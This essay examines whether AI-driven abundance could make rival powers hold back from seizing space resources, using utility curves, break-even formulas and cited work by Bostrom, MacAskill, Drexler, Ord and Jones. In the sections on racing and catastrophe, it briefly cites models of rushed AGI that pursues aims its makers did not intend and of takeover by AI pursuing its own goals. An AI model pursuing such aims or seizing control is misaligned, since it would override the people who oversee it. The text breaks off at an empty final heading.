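# Resource abundance as a reason for rival powers to restrain themselves voluntarily

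## Restraint among several powers: the background

Voluntary restraint under abundance is the proposal that, once advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has made the world far richer, several independent rival powers could restrain themselves without a world government to make them. Its supporters reason that a power already sure of more than it can use has little to gain from seizing the rest.

Writers on the subject call AI transformative if it could do almost all human work, including scientific research. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) picture cheap machines of this kind improving their own successors and speeding up the rest of technology. They take the arrival of such machines this century as a premise and do not try to show that it is likely.

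### Two powers and an open Solar System

Suppose two powers, A and B, both have transformative AI. Each can launch a small cargo of machines that land on an asteroid, mine it, and turn the material into solar panels, factories and copies of themselves. Each can start now or wait.

Restraint here means refraining from irreversible acquisition, such as seizing space resources or overpowering rivals, before humanity has decided how the future should go. While A waits, it can still trade, do research, grow richer on Earth and launch telescopes.

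If A starts, its industry in space feeds its own growth. Suppose that industry doubles every year and A begins three years before B. A will then have eight times as much of it as B for as long as both keep growing at that rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that a country could come to dominate all others in this way without using force, and even without making anyone poorer in absolute terms. A lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others is called a decisive strategic advantage, and it could come from superior weapons or from growth alone.

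Beyond the Solar System, the first power to reach a star may keep it permanently. Nothing travels faster than light, so nobody who sets off later can catch a fleet of probes already moving at close to that speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suspect that a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack, because the distances are huge and a cloud of dust around the system would wreck anything arriving at such speeds. They know of no standard treatment of the question, and they admit that popular portrayals of interstellar war usually favour the attacker.

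So A and B each have a reason to hurry as soon as they suspect the other of preparing a launch. Waiting makes sense for A only if it expects B to wait too, or would lose little if B went first.

### The long reflection

Some philosophers propose a long reflection, a period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what it should value. Their reason for waiting has little to do with keeping the peace. Toby Ord uses the term in his book *The Precipice*, in a passage that opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection*. He writes that once people have made themselves safe from extinction, they can take their time to consider which future they really want.

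The case for delaying settlement of the galaxy starts from the risk of moral error. Aristotle thought about ethics as hard as anyone of his age and still defended slavery. People today may hold views that are just as wrong, with just as much confidence, and a civilisation that settled the galaxy acting on those views would spread the mistake too far to correct it. Waiting ten thousand years seems to sacrifice little by comparison, since that is a hundred-thousandth of a billion years and the stars will burn for much longer than a billion years.

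No one knows how long the reflection should last. The economist Robin Hanson, who calls it a "spectacularly bad idea", cites proposals in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) that range from centuries (Ord) through tens of thousands of years to perhaps a million (William MacAskill, the philosopher who did most to spread the idea). One common worry is that holding everybody back for so long would take a very intrusive world government. Another is that a society that had waited thousands of years might never agree to stop waiting.

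Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, raises a different difficulty. Advocates want humanity to remove existential risks (threats of extinction or permanent ruin) before it reflects. Stocker doubts that anyone can remove those risks without making some momentous and irreversible decisions, possibly including space colonisation. If so, the reflection would begin after a few of the choices it was supposed to precede.

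Powers can restrain themselves without undertaking a long reflection. A and B might hold off for ten years simply to negotiate over who gets what, without doing any moral philosophy. But a long reflection needs restraint from every power able to launch, because one defector is enough to decide the outcome for everyone.

### One authority or several independent powers

An obvious way to stop defectors is to put a single agency in charge. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that people hardly noticed in daily life, but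 a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

Bostrom says all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. His examples include dangerous arms races and a race to colonise space, which, according to a model of Hanson's, would use up much of what the racers were after. In the case of A and B, a singleton could forbid both from launching and enforce the ban.

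The drawback of a singleton is that nobody can correct it. As Bostrom puts it, "All the eggs are in one basket." When a state ruins its economy today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and its reformers can learn from better-run countries. None of these remedies would work under a bad singleton, which might last for ever if its surveillance were good enough. Trying to create a singleton by force, against opponents with real power, would itself be dangerous.

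A singleton can arise without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, considers whether the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area) could grow into a de facto world government, provided that AI then improves fast enough. Bostrom thought that life from Earth would more likely than not end up under a singleton eventually. His later paper with Dafoe and Flynn is more guarded about whether one is desirable. It calls for "conditional stabilization", meaning that some actor should be able to take drastic measures in time if a coordination failure would otherwise end in catastrophe. Setting up a singleton is one of the measures it mentions.

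The alternative is a multipolar world of several independent powers, none able to command the others. In such a world, A and B hold back only if each judges that doing so serves it better. The line between this and a singleton is not entirely sharp, because Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes a self-enforcing moral code that spreads to everyone, so long as it coordinates behaviour worldwide. Voluntary restraint requires less coordination. The powers need only agree on what not to do yet and can remain rivals in everything else, but no higher authority enforces promises between great powers.

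### Fixed and growing pies

Suppose A and B share a pie of 100 slices. Every slice that A gains is a slice that B loses, so the gains and losses add up to zero, and economists call this zero-sum. Now suppose that peace allows both to invest, so that the pie grows to 1,000 slices, while a fight would leave it at 100. This is a positive-sum situation because the total depends on what A and B do, and some outcomes are better for both. With equal shares, each goes from 50 slices to 500. Even a junior partner with only a fifth of the new pie gets 200 slices, twice the whole of the old one.

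Every growing pie still involves a conflict over division, because once the 1,000 slices exist, one more for A is one fewer for B. Size alone also does not make a situation positive-sum. If the pie will reach 1,000 slices whether or not A and B fight, they are just dividing a larger fixed quantity. Stars are partly like that, since cooperation will not make more of them, but what a civilisation gets out of a star does depend on peace, trade and technology.

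### Utility and attitudes to risk

The argument from abundance also needs a measure of how much a given amount of wealth is worth to its owner. A utility function provides one by assigning a number to each outcome, chosen so that the owner always prefers the gamble with the higher average number, weighted by probability.

If someone with no savings gets utility $u(x)=\sqrt{x}$ from x dollars, then $100 gives a utility of 10, $400 gives 20 and $900 gives 30. The first ten points cost $100, the next ten cost $300 and the ten after that cost $500. This is diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit is worth less to its owner than the one before.

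Offer this person a coin flip for $400 or nothing. The average payout is $200, but the average utility is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\sqrt{400}+\tfrac12\cdot\sqrt{0}=10,$$

which is exactly the utility of $100. So they will take $150 in cash over the flip, although the flip pays $50 more on average. That preference is risk aversion, and in this framework it comes entirely from the bend in the curve. Somebody with a straight-line utility function, $u(x)=x$, would turn down the $150 and flip the coin.

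Risk aversion also depends on how large the stake is compared with what one already has. If the first person had a million dollars in the bank and the same square-root curve, the flip would be worth $199.99 to them. Almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over small sums, so the bend matters only when a large part of what a person owns is at stake.

Bostrom and colleagues think that most actors have "fairly rapidly diminishing marginal utility in wealth". Since nobody yet knows who will build advanced AI first, they conclude that most parties would gain from agreeing beforehand to something like an insurance scheme that shares out part of the winnings. They find it plausible that power works the same way for typical individuals. They say most people would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none,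 even though the average number of lives is one in both cases.

These examples appeal to common sense and have no survey or experiment behind them, and much of the second one's force comes from how special one's own life is. A government that already rules itself and is deciding whether to rule others faces a different choice, so its curve may bend much less, or at different points.

### How much there might be

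Over the past century, world output per person doubled about every 35 years. Bostrom and colleagues expect superintelligent AI to raise growth rates dramatically, "plausibly by several orders of magnitude" (hundreds or thousands of times). They rely on Hanson, who argued that an economy run by emulations (software copies of human brains) could double every year or even every month.

They also calculate what such growth could fund. Paying each of the world's 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year would cost about $300 trillion annually. For that to be 5% of world output, output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, depending on whether one adjusts for price differences between countries. Growth on that scale requires roughly six doublings, which would take about 210 years at last century's pace, six years at one doubling a year, or six months at one a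 month.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach similar speeds by starting from how fast people build factories and robots today. They measure physical output because GDP can mislead when some sectors become very cheap. In one example, which they call a toy, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three quarters of them work on doing so, so the stock doubles about every two and a half years. In another, a $100,000 robot replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year and works five times the hours, which pays for the robot in under six months. They conclude that output could double every few years or even months, and they allow for faster peaks, since fruit flies can double their mass in less than a week. All of this assumes robots that can do nearly every skilled job, an assumption a sceptic would challenge.

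A shortage of energy would not stop this growth soon. People now use about 0.01% as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that solar farms in space that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output, and turned a tenth of that into useful work, would supply more than a billion times as much energy as the world uses today.

The largest estimates of available resources count other stars. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate of $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ reachable stars, which assumes that self-replicating probes can travel between galaxies at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light and that no other civilisation is out there. They add a further assumption that may be unrealistic, that we are not living in a computer simulation that will be switched off early. MacAskill and Moorhouse count about 10 billion reachable galaxies with around 100 billion stars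 each, or $10^{21}$ stars. That is ten times the top of the other range, so the estimates are rough even among people who share most of the assumptions. The lowest of these figures is still more than 100 million stars for every person now alive.

Almost all of these stars are very far away. At 99% of the speed of light, probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade, but most of the reachable galaxies would take up to 30 billion years. The star counts therefore matter mainly to actors who barely discount the distant future. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that there may be more such actors once people expect to live extremely long lives. For a government that plans a few decades ahead, the relevant resources are the Sun and the material that orbits it.

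## The argument that abundance makes restraint easy

Suppose two rival powers, A and B, each expect to receive half of everything within reach, and half is far more than either can use. If A tried to take B's half and succeeded, it would only gain more than it could use, and if it failed, it might lose everything. So A leaves B alone, B leaves A alone for the same reason, and neither needs a world government to restrain it.

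### The five premises

This reasoning rests on five claims:

1. The total will be vast.
2. Each power can count on a share of it. This guaranteed share is what a power gets if it does not try to take more.
3. Once a power has a share of that size, further resources add little value for it.
4. A power that tries to take everything risks losing its share. What it has left after a failed attempt is its fallback, which may be nothing at all.
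5. The powers know all this about themselves and about one another.

If the first four claims are true of A, it does better to keep its share than to gamble for the whole. If the total were not vast, half of it might leave A wanting much more. If A cannot count on a share, it has little to lose by fighting, however rich the universe is. If A values every extra star as much as the last one, and failure would leave it with nothing, it will go for the whole once its chance of success exceeds one half. And if A can attack without risking anything, perhaps because it has a decisive strategic advantage, even a trivial gain is reason enough to attack.

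Peace between A and B also depends on the claim about knowledge. If B cannot tell that A is content, B may attack out of fear, and A, knowing this, may strike first even though it wants nothing B has. A also has to know about the coming expansion and believe in it. Otherwise it will go on fighting over what is already there.

### Unlimited plenty and merely vast plenty

The idea that plenty makes ownership pointless is much older than AI. In *Of Justice*, written in the eighteenth century, David Hume imagined a world where nature supplied everyone with whatever the greediest appetite could want. Nobody would farm, sail or work, and people would fill their days with music, poetry and conversation. Hume thought nobody there would have dreamed of property, because anyone whose belongings were taken could just reach out for others equally good.

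Hume found partial examples in the real world. Nobody owned the air, and in fertile countries with few inhabitants people treated land the same way. The sea was a less clear example, because it had room for every ship but states still claimed parts of it, since the trade that crossed it was limited. Defenders of the freedom of the seas always insisted that ships do not use the sea up. Hume remarked that they would never have met any opposition if the profits of navigation had been just as inexhaustible.

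Hume's imaginary world is far more abundant than anything writers on AI expect, since its goods arrive without effort or uncertainty. The resources of space are finite, take work to use, and may go to whoever gets there first, so A and B still need some rule about who gets what. Hume thought the ordinary human condition also lies between plenty and want, and that people in it need property. The modern writers make the weaker claim that abundance would make a division easier to accept, and most of them still want an agreed one.

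### Growth by half and growth by a thousand

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues for the weaker claim in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). By "Paretotopian" he means futures in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off. He considers growth by 50% and growth by a factor of 1,000, and in each case compares an equal division with one in which a single party takes 90%. If the pie has 100 slices today, the results are as follows.

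| | Total | Equal division (A, B) | A takes 90% (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 50, 50 | 90, 10 |
| Growth by 50% | 150 | 75, 75 | 135, 15 |
| Growth by a factor of 1,000 | 100,000 | 50,000, 50,000 | 90,000, 10,000 |

When the pie grows by half, both sides can gain, but one side can still gain much more by taking most of it. If A takes 135 slices, it has nearly three times what it started with, compared with one and a half times under equal division. B is left with less than a third of what it had and would fight hard to prevent that.

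After the thousandfold expansion, even the loser has 200 times its original holding. Drexler argues that, from A's current position, growing from 50 slices to 50,000 matters enormously, while growing further to 90,000 matters relatively little. Getting a substantial share then becomes more important than enlarging it. He thinks disputes over what counts as fair would also become somewhat less intense.

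He then argues that a power that grabs for 90% invites opposition and may start a war that destroys what both sides already have, whereas a proposal that looks reasonably fair attracts support. The extra 40,000 slices would have to compensate A for that risk. He also expects demand to shift towards goods such as software or films, which one person can use without leaving less for others.

Drexler says this argument holds only if the powers understand the prospect of such growth in advance. He puts normal world growth at around 3.5% a year. At that rate, the economy takes about 12 years to grow by half and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold, so no government has ever had to plan for thousandfold growth. A government that doesn't anticipate it will bargain as if the total will grow by only half. The powers must also face, in effect, a single decision about the whole expansion rather than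 a series of small ones.

The weak point is the claim about how much A would care about the extra slices. Drexler supports it by appealing to how most people would feel about doubling a fortune they do not yet have, but offers no evidence about governments. He accepts that a desire for status or power over others would limit the effect.

### What a power can count on

In Drexler's comparison, even the loser gets a tenth of the total. A power that loses a race to advanced AI might get nothing, so the claim that each power can count on a share needs a separate argument.

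The winner's generosity might be enough because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, even very slight generosity would go a long way in a rich enough economy. In one of their examples, an economy could pay everyone $40,000 a year with 5% of its output. By their figures, the ten richest Americans were giving to philanthropy at twice that rate on average. They also imagine a state so rich that it could give everybody on Earth an excellent life by spending 0.1% of its GDP on foreign aid. If a poor state gives 0.1% instead of nothing, hardly anyone notices. For the very rich state, that choice matters more than any other, and going from 0.1% to 1% or 10% might change little.

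They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. In another of their examples, a planner cares mostly about giving people cheap meat and only a little about animals. She permits factory farming while the country is poor, but starts to restrict it once the country is rich enough. This happens however little she cares about animals, provided that she cares at all. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in a world of plenty, making sure that the level of altruism does not end up at zero matters more than raising its average.

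Bostrom and colleagues want policy to aim for this, but they do not predict that it will happen. If B believed it would, B would have less reason to fight, because losing would no longer be a disaster, but A would have no less reason to win. They say that an epsilon-magnanimous future could come about through many actors who each have some influence, or through one extremely powerful actor who happened to be slightly generous, so the argument does not favour a multipolar world over a singleton. It also covers only aims to which the winner has no objection apart from the resources they would use. A winner who hated its old rival's form of government might refuse to tolerate it, however few resources that would take.

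Hume saw that a share of this kind secures little. He imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak to resist mistreatment, or even to make humans suffer for it. The laws of humanity would oblige people to treat the creatures gently, but the creatures would own nothing, because "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." He added that Europeans, believing themselves far superior to the Indians, had thrown off all restraints of justice and even humanity towards them.

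An agreement made before anyone has won gives B a firmer assurance. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first. They think both would sign because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of controlling everything. Both options yield 20% on average, so a country would prefer the guarantee only if each additional unit of resources were worth less to it than the last.

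The argument also applies to a front runner. A leader with an 80% chance of winning everything could promise its rivals a fifth. In return, the rivals would let it keep its lead, which it could use to move more carefully through the period of fastest change.

An agreement to share is hard to enforce because the winner loses its incentive to share once it has won, and by then nobody can compel it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it is "very challenging" to make such commitments credible, but they hope AI could help.

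### A smaller share of a larger total

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that cooperation could benefit even a power that can never have enough. They expect states such as the United States and China to compete by default, perhaps by sabotaging each other. But if cooperation helps the world reach abundance safely, a smaller share of that abundance could be more than a power should expect to win by competing.

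In the earlier example, a fight leaves 100 slices and peace allows 1,000. A power with an even chance of winning can expect 50 slices from fighting, and one with a 90% chance can expect 90. A fifth of the peaceful pie is 200 slices, so even a power that values the thousandth slice as much as the first should prefer that share to fighting, as long as it can count on getting it.

The argument depends on cooperation making the total larger. If A could seize every reachable star without damaging any of them, victory would give it everything that A and its rival would otherwise have divided, and A would again be choosing between a certain share and a chance of the whole. The argument would hold if a war or a carelessly built AI might ruin everything, but A would have to believe that the danger is real.

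The idea has begun to appear in writing on international relations. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite Drexler, and MacAskill and Moorhouse, for the possibility that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. They also raise the opposing worry, which goes back to Thucydides, that uneven growth between countries upsets the balance of power and so causes wars. Suppose A and B start out equal, A's economy doubles every year and B's doubles every two years. After ten years B is 32 times richer than it was, but A's economy is 32 times the size of B's, so B is much less able to defend what it has.

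### Agreeing to share and agreeing to wait

All of these arguments are about dividing resources, but A and B can agree on a division without restraining themselves. They could split space in half and launch immediately, each filling its half with whatever it currently believes in. That might keep the peace, but it would rule out a long reflection.

Rival powers could also agree to delay interstellar settlement even if they disagree completely about who should get what. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries could agree to keep their settlement probes inside the Solar System, either for a limited time or until sending them further has wide support. This would give the powers more time to work out, with the help of superintelligent AI, how to govern settlement.

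A settled division does make waiting easier, because the main reason to hurry is that whoever arrives first keeps what it takes. If B's half will still be B's whenever B gets there, B loses only time by waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar point with a mathematical model of developers racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) that might pursue aims its makers did not intend. Each developer would like to wait and test its system but fears that a rival will deploy first. When the winner takes nearly everything, that fear leads developers to deploy early.

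In the model, a developer rushes once the prize exceeds a threshold. A larger share for the loser raises that threshold, and an equal split makes it infinite, so developers no longer deploy just to be first and instead weigh the expected returns against the risk of misalignment. The paper suggests that a "windfall clause", a treaty mechanism that redistributes the profits of AGI afterwards, could provide this sharing. But the loser has to believe that the winner will pay. If developer B thinks there is a 50% chance that developer A will break the treaty, much of B's reason to rush remains.

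Waiting also depends on different premises. A and B have to trust each other not to launch and believe they would lose little by delaying, a premise that is not among the five claims. They can both wait without reaching the point where more resources add little value.

### What a year of delay costs

A civilisation that sets off later can reach fewer galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant ones out of range. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal leaving Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach anything currently within 16.5 billion light years. This region, which he calls the affectable universe, contains fewer than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can observe today, and it is shrinking.

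*A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), which puts the radius at 16.6 billion light years, treats it as a budget for travel. Anything that takes time uses up the distance that light could have covered meanwhile, so a year's delay costs one light year of radius. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, and a tiny cut in the radius therefore reduces the volume by three times as large a fraction. On Ord's figure, the loss per year is

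$$\frac{3\times 1}{16.5\times 10^{9}}\approx\frac{1}{5.5\times 10^{9}},$$

or one part in 5.5 billion. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's count of 10 billion reachable galaxies, that is about two galaxies a year. A wait of 10,000 years would cost about two parts in a million, and a wait of a million years about 0.02%. Slower probes lose the same fraction, since they start with a smaller reachable sphere and lose correspondingly less of it each year.

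These figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord cautions that this is not settled and that the limits may not apply if the model is wrong about this.

Delay also wastes the energy that stars burn in the meantime. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) measures this loss in lives. If 10 billion people could live around each of the roughly 10 trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, then every second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. But he concludes that speed matters far less than safety, because galaxies last for billions of years. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By that reckoning, a year's delay would lose less than a billionth of the total value.

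Bostrom has in mind a utilitarian who counts every additional life equally. Such a person would be very hard to satisfy with half the stars, since that would mean half the lives. But the same person should gladly wait 10,000 years if that raised the chance of a good future by even a thousandth of a percentage point. An agreement to wait could therefore include powers that no partial share would satisfy. They would still want everything when the wait ended, and they might use the time to prepare to take it.

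### People who want the benefits in their lifetimes

Such tiny fractions are relevant only to someone willing to wait billions of years for a return. The people who run governments will be dead within decades and out of office sooner. A ten-year pause forfeits one part in 550 million of the reachable universe, but if it also delays better medicine and higher incomes, a 65-year-old who expects to live another 20 years loses half her remaining time to enjoy them.

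Bostrom and colleagues take this wish seriously and want progress to come "soon enough" for people now alive to enjoy some of the benefits. Superintelligent AI might lead to medicine that stops ageing, so an older person's survival could depend on whether that AI arrives in 10 years or in 30. But they note that someone who puts little value on distant years of life might prefer to postpone superintelligence until close to death, since its arrival could be dangerous.

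Bostrom reaches a similar result for utilitarians who care only about people who exist or will exist regardless of what we do. They have to weigh the risk that people will die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe will kill everyone, so they cannot simply put safety first.

The strength of the objection depends on what the powers put off. A pause in AI development would delay cures and higher incomes for everybody. If A and B put off only the settlement of other galaxies, they could still cure diseases and get richer on Earth, and nobody alive today would have received anything from a galaxy a billion light years away anyway. The Solar System is a harder case because its energy and materials could begin to provide benefits within a few years. Impatient citizens would therefore want their government to launch for the same reasons that make the rival nervous.

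Impatience also makes it harder to secure restraint by promising future resources. A president who does not care what happens in a million years loses nothing by leaving distant galaxies alone, but a promised share of them will not persuade her to give up anything today.

The prospect of much longer lives could make people more patient, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest, but Bostrom doubts that such people would be easy to satisfy. He accepts that wealth adds little to a person's well-being today once basic needs are met, and remarks that Bill Gates's well-being does not seem dramatically higher than that of many people with far less money. But future technology might let people use resources to gain extra centuries of life and greater mental powers, and he thinks it far from clear that people would value these less as they got more of them. If these gains kept their value, the people most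 willing to wait for their share might also always want a larger one.

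## When a larger share is not worth the risk: the arithmetic

A power that is sure of a tenth of all resources should gamble for the whole only if its chance of winning is high enough. The chance it needs depends on the size of its share, what it would have left if it lost, and how much it values resources beyond its share.

### The break-even chance

Let $R$ be the total, $s$ the fraction of it that A can count on, and $L$ A's fallback. If A holds back, it gets $sR$ for certain, which has a utility of $u(sR)$. If A tries to take everything, it gets $R$ with probability $p$ and $L$ with probability $1-p$, so the attempt has an average utility of $p\,u(R)+(1-p)\,u(L)$. Setting the two equal and solving for $p$ gives

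$$p^*=\frac{u(sR)-u(L)}{u(R)-u(L)}.$$

A does better to attack than to hold back only if its chance of winning is above $p^*$, the break-even chance. The numerator is what the guaranteed share adds to the fallback, and the denominator is what total victory adds to it. If the share takes A three quarters of the way from defeat to total victory, A needs a better than 75% chance of winning to justify an attack.

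Suppose A can count on a tenth of the total and would have one unit left if it lost. The table gives the break-even chance for four utility functions, for totals of 10,000 and one trillion units.

| Utility function | Total of 10,000 | Total of a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, $x$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Square root, $\sqrt{x}$ | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Logarithmic, $\log_{10}x$ | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Bounded, $1-1/x$ | 0.9991 | 0.999999999991 |

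The logarithmic row is easy to check by hand, because the logarithm of 1 followed by some zeros is the number of zeros. With 10,000 units in total, A's share is 1,000, so the break-even chance is 3/4. With a trillion, A's share is 100 billion, so it is 11/12. The bounded function is 0 at one unit, 0.9 at ten and 0.999 at a thousand, but it never reaches 1.

The total in the second column is a hundred million times larger than in the first, but this barely affects the linear and square-root actors. The square-root actor has diminishing marginal utility and will turn down many fair bets, yet it still attacks once its chance of winning reaches about one in three. This is because a tenth of the total gives it $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32, of the utility of the whole, however large the total is. The same holds for any power function $x^a$ with $a$ between 0 and 1. As the total grows and the fallback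 stays fixed, the break-even chance approaches $s^a$ and goes no higher.

So diminishing returns alone are not enough for abundance to calm rivals. The share also has to become worth nearly as much as the whole as both grow. On the logarithmic curve this happens, but slowly. Even if the whole were $10^{21}$ stars and the fallback a single star, the break-even chance would be only 0.95. For it to reach 0.99, the whole would have to be $10^{100}$ times the fallback, a ratio larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. On the bounded curve it happens almost immediately. Which curve fits a given power depends on what that power wants resources for.

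### A merciful winner makes the gamble cheaper

In the table, a loser keeps one unit however large the total is. Bostrom and colleagues hoped for a kinder winner, who would give the losers a sliver of a very rich economy. Suppose that losers keep 0.1% of everything. With a total of 10,000 units, A's fallback is then 10 units, and the logarithmic break-even chance is

$$p^*=\frac{\log_{10}1{,}000-\log_{10}10}{\log_{10}10{,}000-\log_{10}10}=\frac{3-1}{4-1}\approx0.67.$$

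With a trillion units, the fallback is a billion and the result is (11 − 9)/(12 − 9), which is again 0.67. Adding resources doesn't change the result, because the share, the fallback and the prize all grow in proportion. Each of the other three curves also gives a constant figure at every size: 0.10 for the linear actor, 0.29 for the square root and 0.99 for the bounded function.

A winner's mercy therefore calms a frightened B, but it also makes a failed attack less harmful to the attacker. With a trillion units at stake, an actor with logarithmic utility needs only a 67% chance of success to attack, down from 92% without mercy.

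Models that treat defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe can make agreements look safer than they are. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models states racing for advanced AI and treats defeat as equal to nuclear war or a takeover by AI pursuing its own aims. The paper admits that this is probably unrealistic, since states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by machines. That preference could make breaking an agreement somewhat more tempting, particularly when the risk of catastrophe is low.

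A winner could try to be generous only to rivals that had never attacked it, which would raise $s$ in the formula and leave $L$ unchanged. If peaceful powers could count on half of 10,000 units and a defeated attacker kept one, the logarithmic break-even chance would be 0.92 instead of 0.75. But the winner would have to be willing to leave a whole population with almost nothing because its government had started a war, and a winner generous enough to share half of everything might not be.

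On the bounded curve, this reason for restraint can be very weak. If the total is a trillion and losers keep a billion, a defeated A still has all but a billionth of the greatest utility it could have. A should hold back unless it is 99% sure of winning, but defeat and victory would give it nearly the same utility. Almost any other motive, such as a dislike of killing or a hatred of B's government, would therefore decide whether it fights.

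### When fighting might destroy everything

An attack can also end without a winner. Suppose nobody could defeat A, but the fighting has a chance $q$ of destroying everything. If A considers destruction exactly as bad as being left with one unit, it faces the same gamble as in the table, with $1-q$ in place of $p$. It should hold back whenever $q$ is greater than $1-p^*$.

The linear actor holds back once the chance of destruction reaches 90%, and the square-root actor does so at a little under 70%. The logarithmic actor's threshold is 25% if the total is 10,000 units and about 8% if it is a trillion. The bounded actor's threshold is about one in 1,100 with the smaller total and nine in a trillion with the larger.

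A winner's mercy makes no difference to these thresholds, because they assume that A will win. They apply only to the danger that an attack adds. If B might destroy the world even while A waits, that risk exists whether or not A attacks, and it gives A less reason to hold back. When A is also unsure of winning, the chance that the world survives must be multiplied by A's chance of winning if it does. A logarithmic actor with a break-even chance of 0.75, facing a 20% chance of destruction, would need a 94% chance of winning if the world survived.

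The logarithmic figures depend heavily on how bad we assume destruction is. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an actor with this curve would refuse even the smallest risk of ending up with nothing, and no real government behaves like that. Counting destruction as one unit avoids the problem, but the choice is arbitrary. If A counted destruction as a thousandth of a unit instead, the risk needed to deter it in the smaller world would fall from 25% to 14%.

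In a race for superintelligence, $q$ could be large. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and would have grounds to attack it. Only a system whose abilities grew extremely fast would give such an advantage, and such a system would also be the hardest to control. These are good reasons to worry about a race between rivals of similar strength, but they are weaker for a power that already has reliable machines and can disarm everyone else in an afternoon. They also do not establish whether the danger is 5% or 25%, a difference that may change a logarithmic actor's decision.

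### How much existential risk is worth taking

The shape of the curve matters just as much when there is no rival. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for the wealth AI could bring. In the simpler of his two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The society chooses how long to run the AI.

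Jones uses a family of utility functions with a parameter $\gamma$ that measures how sharply they bend. The logarithm has $\gamma=1$, and a curve with the same shape as $1-1/x$ has $\gamma=2$. The square root would have $\gamma=1/2$, but he concentrates on values of 1 and above. He sets the utility of death at zero.

In this model, people should keep running the AI until a year of life is worth as much to them as ten years of consumption, ten being the growth rate divided by the annual risk. In the United States today, by his estimate, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is roughly six. It rises as people get richer, since each extra dollar means less to them and they have more to lose by dying. On a logarithmic curve it rises slowly and on more sharply bent curves it rises fast, with these results:

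| Curve | Years of running the AI | Consumption grows by a factor of | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=1$ (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| $\gamma=2$ | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| $\gamma=3$ | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the society should stop at a ratio of five. It is already past that, so it should never switch the AI on, whichever of these curves it has. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

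His other model has a single risk at the start instead of one every year, and it compares AI with ordinary growth of 2%. With $\gamma=2$, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI delivered infinite consumption on the first day, the acceptable risk would rise only to 7.1%, because utility has a ceiling and people were already approaching it. If the utility curve is very close to logarithmic, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 35% to 93%. With an exactly logarithmic curve, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing. He cautioned in an interview with Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive.

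The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives. With $\gamma=2$, halving the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, raises it from 4.9% to 29%. The gain is in years of life, which is also what extinction takes away, so its value does not fade as people get richer. This matters more for the decision to build AI at all than for the decision to attack a rival, because if A's guaranteed share already pays for the same medicine, B's share adds no years to anyone's life in A.

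Jones's logarithmic society takes more risk as the prize grows, whereas the logarithmic power in the break-even table takes less, because their safe options differ. A society that turns down AI gets ordinary growth, however much AI would have brought, but a power that leaves its rival alone gets a tenth of the total, so its safe option grows with the prize. Suppose instead that A could count on exactly 1,000 units whatever the total was. With 10,000 units in all, its break-even chance of winning would still be 3/4. With a trillion, it would be 3/12, so A would fight for the whole at any chance above one in four.

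Abundance therefore restrains a power of this kind only if the guaranteed share is a fraction of the total. A fixed payment, such as $40,000 a year for every citizen, leaves A with more reason to gamble as the economy grows.

### Two powers and a deal

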